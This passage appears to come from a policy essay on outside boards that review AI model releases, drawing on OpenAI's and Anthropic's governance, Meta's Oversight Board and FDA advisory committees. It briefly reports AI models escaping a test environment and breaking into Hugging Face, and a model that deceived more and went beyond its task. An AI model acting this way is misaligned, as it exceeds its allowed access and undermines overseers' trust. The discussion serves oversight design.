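Publishing a board's findings allows people who have no agreement with the board to put pressure on the developer. *How to design an AI ethics board* lists several forms of pressure, including public outcry, resignations from the board, open letters from employees who threaten to leave, and shareholder campaigns. Employees may have the most influence, since developers compete hard for researchers.

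A comply-or-explain rule requires the developer to follow the board's recommendation or publish its reasons for not doing so. British stock-market rules have applied this approach to corporate governance since the 1990s. The developer has to write down an argument for overriding the board, and may drop the override if nobody can find a good one. But a developer could also respond with a short, empty statement, so the rule has to specify what an explanation must contain.

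The strength of a power to delay a release depends on who can end the delay. OpenAI (2025) described a committee of its directors that could hold back a release until the company had resolved the safety concerns. If the committee judges when that has happened, it has a veto. An outside board is more likely to be given a limited power, such as one delay of up to 30 days per release, during which it has to name the evidence it is waiting for. The developer can launch after the 30 days regardless, but by then it will either know the result of the missing test or have visibly refused to run it.

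If the review board has an overridable veto, its objection stops the launch until the company's directors vote. *How to design an AI ethics board* suggests that the directors should need the same majority to override the objection as the review board reached in making it. If four of five reviewers (80 per cent) objected, eight of nine directors would have to vote for release, and if three objected, six would. This moves the decision away from the managers who promised a launch date, but it changes little if the chief executive can count on the directors' votes.

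### What a contract can enforce

A company can dissolve a committee of its own staff, so a promise to obey one has little legal force. An outside board can be a separate legal entity, and the developer can sign a contract not to release a model that the board has rejected. *How to design an AI ethics board* points out that even then the board cannot force the company to comply, and the company would at most be liable for breach of contract.

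That liability could be small. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate the other party for its own losses, and the board loses almost nothing when a dangerous model goes on sale. The people who might be hurt have no contract with the developer. The board and the developer could agree in advance on a sum for each breach, but American courts usually refuse to enforce a sum far above the likely loss, because they regard it as a penalty.

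The board could instead ask a judge to forbid the launch. Judges grant such orders when money would be a poor remedy, which is arguably true here. But the board would have to learn of the launch beforehand and persuade a judge within days. If the company is publishing the model's weights, an order that comes even a day after the launch would be useless. The board's trustees would also have to be willing to sue a company that helps pay for the board.

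Directors' legal duties may also limit what a company can promise. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors manage a company unless its certificate of incorporation (its founding document) provides otherwise, and they owe it loyalty and care. Accepting advice to postpone a launch is easily compatible with those duties, because courts rarely second-guess informed directors who act in good faith. It is more doubtful that directors can promise to obey every future decision of an outside body, since they would be giving up the judgement they were elected to exercise. *How to design an AI ethics board* raises the possibility of such limits but does not say how far they reach. A clause that lets directors override the review board in specified circumstances reduces the problem, which is a reason to prefer an overridable veto to an absolute one.

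Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to follow a review board's recommendation even when it would reduce profit, because the law requires them to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. But directors can still put profit first in a particular decision, so this legal form alone doesn't protect a review board's recommendation.

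### How accurate a board has to be

A board whose judgement is good enough may not need any of these powers. Suppose a developer gains 1 from a safe release and loses 4 from a harmful one. If the chance of harm is *p*, its expected gain is 1 − 5*p*, so it releases the model whenever *p* is below 20 per cent. Society also gains 1 from a safe release but loses 19 from a harmful one, because most of the harm falls on people other than the developer. Its expected gain is 1 − 20*p*, so it benefits from release only when *p* is below 5 per cent. If everybody puts the chance of harm at 10 per cent before the review, the developer would release the model despite the expected loss to society.

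If 10 of 100 proposed releases are harmful, an accurate board that objects to 80 per cent of harmful releases and 20 per cent of safe ones will object to 8 harmful releases and 18 safe ones. A release the board objects to therefore has an 8 in 26, or 31 per cent, chance of being harmful. That is above the developer's own limit on the chance of harm, so the developer stops the release voluntarily.

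A weaker board objects to 60 per cent of harmful releases and 30 per cent of safe ones. Out of 10 harmful and 90 safe releases, it objects to 6 harmful and 27 safe ones, so an objection raises the estimated chance of harm from 10 per cent to only 18 per cent (6 in 33). The developer can take this advice seriously and still go ahead, because it expects to gain about 0.09 from the release. It stops only if it would lose more than that by overriding the board.

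| For every 100 proposed releases | Harmful ones that go ahead | Safe ones stopped | Developer's total | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No board, or a weak board that the developer ignores | 10 | 0 | 50 | −100 |
| Weak board that the developer obeys | 4 | 27 | 47 | −13 |
| Accurate board | 2 | 18 | 64 | 34 |
| No releases at all | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

An accurate board leaves the developer 14 better off. The developer loses 18 good launches but avoids eight bad ones that would have left it 32 worse off. A developer in this position should want the board's advice even if it would never accept a veto. Obeying the weak board leaves the developer only 3 worse off and society 87 better off, so outside authority helps most in that case.

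Authority does not make up for a board's poor judgement, however. Even when the developer always obeys the weak board, four of the 67 releases it approves are harmful. That is 6 per cent, which is still above society's limit, and in this model society would be better off with no releases at all. A founder choosing between better reviewers and a stronger contract should usually start with the reviewers.

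The odds that a release is harmful start at 1 to 9, and the developer stops the release if they reach 1 to 4. A board can therefore rely on advice alone if it objects to harmful releases at least 2.25 times as often as to safe ones. The accurate board meets this threshold with a ratio of 4, but the weaker board's ratio of 2 is too low.

A power to delay the release can close that gap by giving the weaker board time for another review. If different reviewers with the same accuracy judge the release independently and also object, the estimated chance of harm rises to 31 per cent, and the developer stops voluntarily. Real reviewers share some blind spots, so another review would raise the estimate by less.

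The override cost of 0.09 in the model is 9 per cent of what a safe release earns, or about $91 million for a launch worth $1 billion. Even without a fine, a company could lose that much if customers or researchers left. Lawsuits could also deter an override, because a published objection proves that the developer had a warning. If that raised the developer's loss from a harmful release from 4 to just over 4.5, it would no longer gain by overriding the weak board.

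The model assumes that the developer and the board start from the same estimate, but a real developer knows its AI system better and may have sound reasons to disagree. It also treats release as all or nothing, though a developer can often give access to fewer people or fix the fault and resubmit. It leaves out competition, and a developer that expects a competitor to launch something similar next week loses more by waiting, while the wait is perhaps less useful. Reviewers in the model behave the same however much power they have, but real reviewers may hesitate to object when their objections can stop a billion-dollar launch. The model also assumes that the developer submits every release, including the ones it is worried about. The accuracy figures are invented, since nobody has measured how often a release board would be right.

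### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

At present, the people who can stop a release work for the developer or sit on its boards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, drawn from different parts of the company, assesses risks and makes recommendations to the leadership. The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors that OpenAI announced in May 2024, is above it.

The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and obtained commitments in return for not objecting. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the main ones:

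- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract is to give it an effective right of approval over the business's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.
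- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the business but can attend its board meetings and receives what its directors receive.

In the model, the mission rule would remove the conflict, because a director barred from considering profit has no reason to accept a 20 per cent chance of harm when society's limit is 5 per cent.

The states can enforce these terms. Disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Customers and members of the public are not parties to the memorandum. OpenAI can change the committee's authority if it gives California advance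 notice.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said it had met no pushback. The public still does not know when or why the committee made those requests.

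The group also found reasons for doubt. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, and has not explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. If OpenAI classed a launch date as a commercial question, the rule about the mission might not apply. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff. In September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board.

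Part-time directors without staff depend on management for information. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had been told about earlier failures of the same kind. A board that reviewed only releases would not have covered these models, because they were still in testing.

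A shared board could help with the shortage of staff by sending its recommendation on an OpenAI model to this committee as well as to management. The committee can halt the release, and its members are not allowed to weigh profit against safety. The recommendation would give them an assessment that management had not written.

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, report that directors appointed by the trust now hold a majority on Anthropic's board. The trust's influence over a release is therefore indirect. Yoshino and Lemos call the trust innovative but object that its governing agreement is secret, that its trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders have poorly understood powers to override it. An outsider cannot tell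 whether shareholders could use those powers during a dispute about a launch. Under the White House accord that Rugaber and colleagues describe, directors' committees will evaluate auditors' reports, a role even further removed from deciding on a release.

### How OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the model did poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed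 to do when pursuing a task.

The decision had commercial drawbacks for OpenAI, which had planned to release the model in October and announced the delay on the eve of its annual developer conference. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* later presented a successor for customers' hardest projects, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. Customers therefore waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on the original October date.

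This shows that a developer will sometimes give up revenue when a model falls short of the developer's own standard, but not what happens when a model meets that standard and would fail a stricter one. In the theoretical model, this happens whenever the chance of harm is between 5 and 20 per cent. Developers don't announce such cases because, from their point of view, nothing has gone wrong. Neither Beaumont nor Jackson mentions the Safety and Security Committee, so it is unclear from their accounts whether it played a part.

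OpenAI also writes the Preparedness Framework, the standard it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025. The framework said that OpenAI would update it before any model reached a "critical" level of capability, but OpenAI designated an Astra model as critical in cybersecurity before it had written the safeguards for that level. It said in August 2026 that it would update the framework. If a developer can write the safeguards after it has seen the model, an outside board cannot treat compliance with them as independent evidence of safety.

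In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, outside scientists welcomed the delay but did not want such decisions left to OpenAI. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said these choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He called for independent oversight and wanted to know how OpenAI had reached its decision. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield asked for enforceable rules led by governments. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but said the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm.

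A shared board that published its reasons would meet much of Barez's request but would not satisfy Newman-Griffis or Jackson. Jackson argues that no private company should decide whether its own model is safe enough to release, and wants governments to decide instead. Jackson adds that the companies trailing OpenAI have strong incentives to hurry, and advice would have the least effect on them.

### Meta's Oversight Board

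Meta's Oversight Board is the only outside board known to have made decisions that bind a large technology company. Meta set it up in 2019, after several crises over what Facebook allowed people to post. The board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post.

Meta funds a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named people. The trust funds a limited liability company, which contracts with the board's members to review posts on Facebook and Instagram. The trustees manage the company and formally appoint the members. No member has an employment contract with Meta, and Meta cannot stop a member's pay after an unwelcome ruling. But Meta appoints the trustees and decides whether to pay again when its advance funding runs out.

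The board makes binding rulings on individual posts. It also makes recommendations about Meta's wider policies, and Meta has to respond to these publicly but doesn't have to adopt them. By July 2026, the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to Yoshino and Lemos, who are both members. By the board's own count, Meta had adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

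This is a high rate for advice, but the board itself did the counting, and "in part" can include small concessions. Some of the recommendations may have asked for changes that Meta already had in mind. A better test would count only the recommendations that Meta had publicly opposed before the board made them and then adopted in full.

Yoshino and Lemos wrote their article as advice to AI companies. They want overseers who can bind the company on some questions and demand a public answer on the others. The overseers should apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, such as the international human rights law on which their own board relies. They should publish their decisions, and explain how they reach them. As a minimum, the two ask for:

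- funding that the company cannot take back
- members from around the world, with fixed and staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without cause
- published decisions with reasons
- a defined remit and a duty to act, with room to adapt as the company's problems change
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

Yoshino and Lemos have an obvious interest in the reputation of the board model they recommend, and they concede that their board is far from perfect. Most of the items on their list would still suit a release board. The remit and the public response would be easy to adopt, but the power to make binding decisions would be the hardest to transfer.

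### How far a post resembles a model

Meta loses almost nothing by obeying a ruling on a post, because Facebook carries billions of posts and restoring one does not affect the company's revenue. In the decision model, hardly any penalty is therefore needed to make Meta comply. A developer facing a rejected launch would have far more to gain from an override, since the product may have cost billions of dollars to develop.

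Outsiders can judge whether an Oversight Board ruling was sensible because anyone can read the disputed post. A release board relies on a confidential file, so the public has to take much of its reasoning on trust. The Oversight Board also works from written community standards and an established body of law, but no comparable body of law defines an acceptable chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon.

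Mistakes are easier to correct in content moderation than in model release. A moderation board that wrongly leaves a post up can order its removal later, although the post may already have done damage. A release board has to predict what people will do with a model before they have it. If it wrongly approves publishing the model's weights, it cannot correct the mistake.

Posts also far outnumber launches, so the Oversight Board can choose cases that raise a general point and build up a line of decisions. A release board has to review whatever developers submit, perhaps a dozen or two launches a year, on the developers' schedule.

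A proposed launch is more like the questions on which Meta kept the final decision. The Oversight Board's policy recommendations can affect every user and change how Meta runs its products, and Meta agreed only to answer them. It accepted binding decisions only where giving up control had little effect on its business. The Board is therefore weak evidence that developers would accept a binding veto over launches. Its record does support comply or explain, because it shows a large company publicly answering several hundred recommendations it had not requested.

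The board's decisions could still be binding on small matters. A developer might let the board make final rulings on which research teams get access to its models, which was the original purpose of the 2022 proposal. The developer would have little at stake in each ruling and could end the access if something went wrong, and there might be enough cases for a pattern to form. If the arrangement worked for two years, the board could point to that record when asking for power over launches.

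For launches, a new board should ask for a comply-or-explain rule and the power to delay a launch once, for up to 30 days. For published weights, it should also ask for a veto that only the directors can override, because a mistaken release can't be undone. Each developer should agree to these terms in a separate contract, because a joint promise by developers to obey the board would raise the competition law problems that Felstead describes.

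### A rule for publication

How well a comply-or-explain rule works depends on what the board and the developer publish and when. If the board published every objection immediately, a developer that accepted the advice would face the same embarrassment as one that ignored it. The board should therefore time publication so that developers benefit from complying.

| What the developer does | When the recommendation appears | What the developer publishes |
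|---|---|---|
| Releases the model with the board's approval | On the day of release | A link to the recommendation |
| Accepts advice to defer or reject | When it releases a revised version, or after six months if it has not | Nothing, unless it wishes to |
| Overrides the recommendation | At least 7 days before a launch, or 30 days before it publishes weights | An explanation, on the same day |

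A release that ignores one of the board's conditions counts as an override. Announcing an override a week before launch gives directors, customers and regulators time to object while they can still affect the outcome. Rivals also learn of the launch a week early, which developers will dislike, but a developer can avoid this by following the board's advice. When the board sends its recommendation, it should also publish a digital fingerprint of the text, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. The code reveals nothing about the product, and readers can use it later to confirm that nobody softened the recommendation after the developer complained.

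The published version contains the recommendation, the number of votes on each side, every reviewer's estimate, the dissents and the members' declared interests. The board may withhold only three kinds of detail: instructions that would help someone misuse the model, trade secrets such as training methods, and personal information. A security flaw stays secret until the developer has fixed it or 90 days have passed, whichever comes first. If the board and the developer disagree about a passage, the board leaves it out for the time being and states that it disagreed.

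A developer that overrides the board has to explain which of the board's findings it disputes and on what evidence. It also has to give its own estimate of the chance of harm and the limit it applies, describe what it has done in place of what the board asked for, say who made the decision and whether the directors voted, and state what would make it withdraw the model. Within two days, the chair checks that the explanation covers all five points, without judging whether the answers are right. If any is missing, the board announces that the developer has not explained its decision, and the contract bars the launch until it does.

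In the earlier example, the board advised a developer to defer version 4.1 for 21 days and run 200 trials with network administration tools. An explanation that met the rule might read:

> The company will launch version 4.1 on 12 May, although the board advised it to wait. It has completed 60 of the 200 trials, and the model exceeded its permissions in one of them. The board believes all the trials must be finished before the launch. The company disagrees because it has switched off connections to network administration tools until the trials are finished. With those connections off, it estimates a 3 per cent chance of serious harm in the first year, below its own limit of 5 per cent. The directors approved the launch on 4 May by six votes to three. The company will withdraw the model if it exceeds its permissions on any customer's network, and will publish the remaining results by 2 June.

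The board had said it would approve the release only if the model stayed within its permissions in all 200 trials, so readers can see that the model has not met that condition. Customers can ask whether their own staff could switch the connections back on, and journalists can ask the three directors why they voted against the launch.

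## What happens when the recommendation is overruled

No developer has overridden a shared release board, because no such board has yet issued a recommendation. Other advisory bodies have records of what happened when someone rejected or bypassed their advice. The advisory committees at the FDA, the American drug regulator, have the longest record.

### How often the FDA departs from its committees

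*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) covers 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation 22 per cent of the time. In three-quarters of those disagreements the FDA was stricter than its advisers, for instance by turning down a product they had favoured.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA acted in line with 262 of 298 committee recommendations, or 88 per cent. When it disagreed about a new drug, it was usually more lenient than the committee, which seems to contradict the earlier study.

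Most of that contradiction comes from when the researchers counted. The earlier study followed each product for one year after the vote. Daval and colleagues counted after one year and again in November 2022, and the direction of their result reversed between the two counts.

| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, but no approval | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
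| Committee against, but the FDA approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 73 per cent | 20 per cent |

Many of the decisions counted as stricter were slow approvals, and many of the lenient ones came years after the vote, when the company may have had new evidence. The median approval took more than 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. But timing explains little of the gap between the studies' overall rates, because after one year the FDA still disagreed with only 14 per cent of votes on new drugs. The earlier study also included medical devices and covered partly different years.

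An approval two years after a negative vote does not necessarily mean that the FDA overruled its committee. The agency could have settled the question by asking the committee to vote again, but it did so for only eight drugs. Six of them had lost the first vote and won the second, and the FDA approved all eight.

Some committees voted to wait for the results of a trial, as a release board does when it defers. The FDA waited before it allowed a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, but it approved two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before the results its advisers wanted were available. It also approved four of the five drugs on which committees had tied, which supports a rule that ties count against a release.

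A developer would probably follow its review board's advice less often than the FDA follows that of its advisory committees, because the developer earns revenue from a model it releases against the board's advice, while the FDA earns nothing from the sale of a drug it approves.

### Aducanumab

The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis suggested the drug would fail. A later analysis found a benefit at the high dose in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. No members said yes, ten said no, and one was uncertain.

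The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021 through accelerated approval, a faster route which allows approval based on an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Here the effect was the removal of amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. The FDA overrode its advisory committee on a basis it had not asked the committee to vote on. A developer could do the same by asking its review board to vote on one kind of release and then announcing another.

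Three committee members resigned within days, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. The approval stood, though in July the FDA narrowed the recommended use to people with mild disease.

Buyers then restricted use of the drug, which the committee had been unable to do. Several large hospital systems declined to give it to patients. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen, which had first charged $56,000 a year, later halved the price but sold very little. In January 2024 it announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm the benefit, saying it was moving resources to other Alzheimer's treatments. The commercial failure therefore doesn't prove that the committee was right about the science.

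Medicare beneficiaries also paid for the decision, though they had no part in it. Medicare raised its standard monthly premium by $21.60 for 2022, and about half of the increase was a reserve in case it had to cover the drug. The decision damaged the FDA's reputation, and Daval and colleagues cite the case as a warning against overruling advisers without adequate justification.

### Axon's armed drones

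The AI Ethics Board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, spent more than a year considering a plan to mount Tasers on drones, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a small pilot, in which police would use the drone only when it might keep them from firing a gun.

On 2 June, just over a week after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to place armed drones in schools and other public places and surround those places with live-streaming cameras. Nine members resigned four days later.

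The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) settles most of the disagreement between accounts over how many members the board had and whether Axon consulted it. The eight-to-four vote accounts for 12 members, and the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, a summary of the resigning members' later report, confirms that nine of 12 left. The figure of 11 refers to Axon's first board. Axon consulted the board on the police pilot but never asked it to evaluate the plan for schools. Members heard about that plan early enough to plead with the company to pull back, but Axon went ahead despite its commitment to consult them.

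The nine therefore resigned mainly because Axon had bypassed them. They wrote that they had always known they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They had drawn up safeguards in case the company ran the pilot against their recommendation. For example, Axon was never to release a drone that could fire by itself, and police would need legislators' permission before using the drones.

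Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had defended the announcement as part of a public conversation about school safety. The company halted the project as the nine board members resigned, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The announcement had also caused a wider public outcry, so it is hard to know how much the resignations contributed to the decision. When the resigning members later published their reasons for opposing the pilot, Axon was again promoting armed drones at a company conference. By September 2023, Axon had bought a maker of military drones.

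The members gave up a lot by leaving. They credited the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool that collected social media data. They had also been able to see the company's plans and warn legislators about them. An advisory board can resign only once, so it also needs milder responses to an override, such as publishing its objection or refusing to review the company's next product until the company responds.

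### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI have run a rare example of a release board shared by two organisations, the Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, they established its processes in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a further product, and they used the process for several models, including GPT-4. Unlike the shared board proposed at Stanford, it was run by two companies that both stood to gain from a release.

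Roose (2024) reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said he had been told that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval first. In his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

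Microsoft initially denied this. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said in the first version of the story, which the NZ Herald also published, that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. Microsoft reversed its denial after the story came out, when Shaw said further research had turned up a small trial in which Bing mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He confirmed that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand, though it gave approval later.

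OpenAI's spokeswoman told Roose that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. A year earlier, Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, had said that OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it publicly. Both his statement and Microsoft's admission can be true if a small trial inside a search engine doesn't count as a public release. But the people in India who used Bing still received the model's answers. A release board's rules should therefore define a trial of any size on live users as a release.

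In 2026, The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft had proceeded anyway, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The test also came up that year in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman briefly in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

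The court also heard about a second possible bypass. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026). Musk's lawyers made a similar claim about GPT-4 Turbo. They had hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofits, and asked him to assume the claim was true. He replied that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). His point holds even though Musk's side hired him, because one harmless release does not show that it is safe to skip reviews.

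When two companies share a board and both hold the model, either can go ahead without the other, a weakness that a single company's board does not have. Altman told the Senate that Microsoft was the only outsider to which OpenAI gave the weights of its most powerful models, so OpenAI probably couldn't have ended the Indian test by cutting off access. Developers that share a board should agree that whichever one trained the model will not give the other a version capable of serving users until the board has finished its review.

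### The bird flu papers

Advisers can also withdraw a recommendation before it takes effect. In the autumn of 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to the journal Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to Nature. Both described mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. The board advised the journals to publish the findings but leave out details that could help someone misuse them.

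The World Health Organization brought experts together in February 2012. Kawaoka and Fouchier presented unpublished data at the meeting, clarified key points and then revised their papers. The US government asked NSABB to review the papers again in late March. Members read the new versions, questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

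The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. They thought the details could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka believed he had helped change their minds by explaining how few mutations the circulating viruses would need. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone make a dangerous virus, and that existing surveillance was too slow to make much use of the details.

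One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, also objected to how the government had run the meeting. CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* quotes his complaint that the agenda "was not designed to promote a balanced reconsideration". Another dissenter, David Relman, said the concerns in Osterholm's letter were legitimate.

The US National Institutes of Health accepted the new advice in April. The Dutch government was still using export-control law to keep Fouchier from submitting his revised paper (CIDRAP News, *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, 2012). Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

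The board saw new evidence and voted again before anyone published, so the difference between its first recommendation and the outcome doesn't show that the journals ignored it. With aducanumab, by contrast, the FDA never asked its committee to vote on the new basis for approval.

Osterholm's complaint shows why a second vote needs its own rules. Without them, whoever wants a different answer can call the meeting, choose the speakers and keep asking until the board gives in. A release board should reopen a case only for evidence it has not seen, let its own chair set the agenda, and invite at least one expert who supports the original advice. It should then publish both votes and identify the evidence that changed the result.

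The board drew two lessons that apply to AI. It wanted scientists and funders to address such risks early in a project, before a paper was ready to publish. It also saw an urgent need for a way to share sensitive findings with only the people who needed them. Without one, it had to choose between full publication and removing details that health officials might need. AI developers can already limit access in this way to models they host, but not to weights they publish.

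### What the overrides cost

| Case | What happened to the advice | Who bore the cost | What publicity or resignations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab | The FDA overrode it | The FDA's reputation, Biogen and people who paid Medicare premiums | Approval stood, but buyers stayed away |
| Axon | The company bypassed its board | The board, which lost nine members, and the company's reputation | The project stopped, at least for a time |
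| Bing in India | Microsoft did not ask for it beforehand | Users who did not know about the test | Microsoft admitted the test in 2024 |
| Bird flu papers | The board changed it | The authors, who waited several months, and the board's credibility | Nobody resigned to force a change, and new evidence did more than publicity |

Publicity had the most effect when it reached someone with independent power over the product. Medicare could refuse to pay for aducanumab regardless of the FDA's decision. Axon depends on police departments and the city governments that fund them, so it could lose sales in a public scandal. In India, the users didn't know there was anything to object to, and GPT-4 had been on sale for more than a year by the time the story became public.

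The most useful readers of a release board's objection are therefore large customers, insurers and public agencies that buy AI products. Before its first case, the board can ask them whether they want to receive its recommendations. This arrangement is more likely to affect a launch than a press release sent afterwards, and none of them has to promise to follow the board.

These are only four cases, and they became well known because something went wrong. When a company ignores advice without consequences, it usually goes unreported. The cases can therefore show how an override happens, but not how often one does harm.

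### Reading a board's record

If developers have overridden one of a release board's 20 recommendations, the observed override rate is 5 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 1 to 24 per cent. Over the long run, developers might almost always follow the board's advice, or they might reject nearly a quarter of it. Even with no overrides in 20 cases, the true rate could be as high as 16 per cent. The FDA's longer record, with 36 disagreements in 298 cases, gives a narrower interval of about 9 to 16 per cent.

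The rate also depends on which recommendations are counted. A developer that has proposed a release will hardly ever override an approval, so approvals make the record look better without testing whether the board has any influence. If 18 of the 20 recommendations were approvals and two were objections, the developers overrode half of the objections. Two cases are far too few for a reliable rate, but only those two test the board's influence. The FDA agreed with its committees 88 per cent of the time overall, yet by November 2022 it had approved a third of the new drugs they had voted against.

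Even a precise rate would not show why the two sides agreed. Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA's advisers may persuade the agency, predict what it was going to do anyway, or agree with it because it organised the committee to favour a particular result. A release board could also have a high agreement rate because developers send it only easy cases, or because its members avoid conflict. Each of the three invented boards below made 20 recommendations, and developers followed 19.

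| | Persuasive board | Board with easy cases | Board that avoids conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections overridden | 1 of 8 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Releases that came to the board | 20 of 22 | 20 of 60 | 20 of 22 |
| Releases the developer changed during review | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Serious incidents within a year | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The second row is easy to forget because a board's files don't contain the releases it never saw. At the FDA, the number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, while agreement stayed high. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier study's finding that committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010 but only 6 per cent in 2021. The FDA may have had good reasons to hold fewer meetings, since meetings are expensive and slow. But an agreement rate leaves out any disagreements the agency avoided by not asking a committee. A release board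 should publish how many releases each developer made and how many of those the board reviewed.

### Better signs that a board works

Advice often takes effect before a vote, when a developer changes the release after seeing reviewers' questions. An agreement rate misses this or counts it as an ordinary approval. To measure this effect, the board can keep the developer's original submission and compare it with the release the board approved. For each important difference, the chair records who first suggested the change, and the developer confirms or disputes the entry.

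Developers would have made some changes without the board. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. If a board had been reviewing the model, it might easily have claimed the credit. When the developer submits the file, it should therefore list the problems it already plans to fix, so that the board can count only changes that are not on the list.

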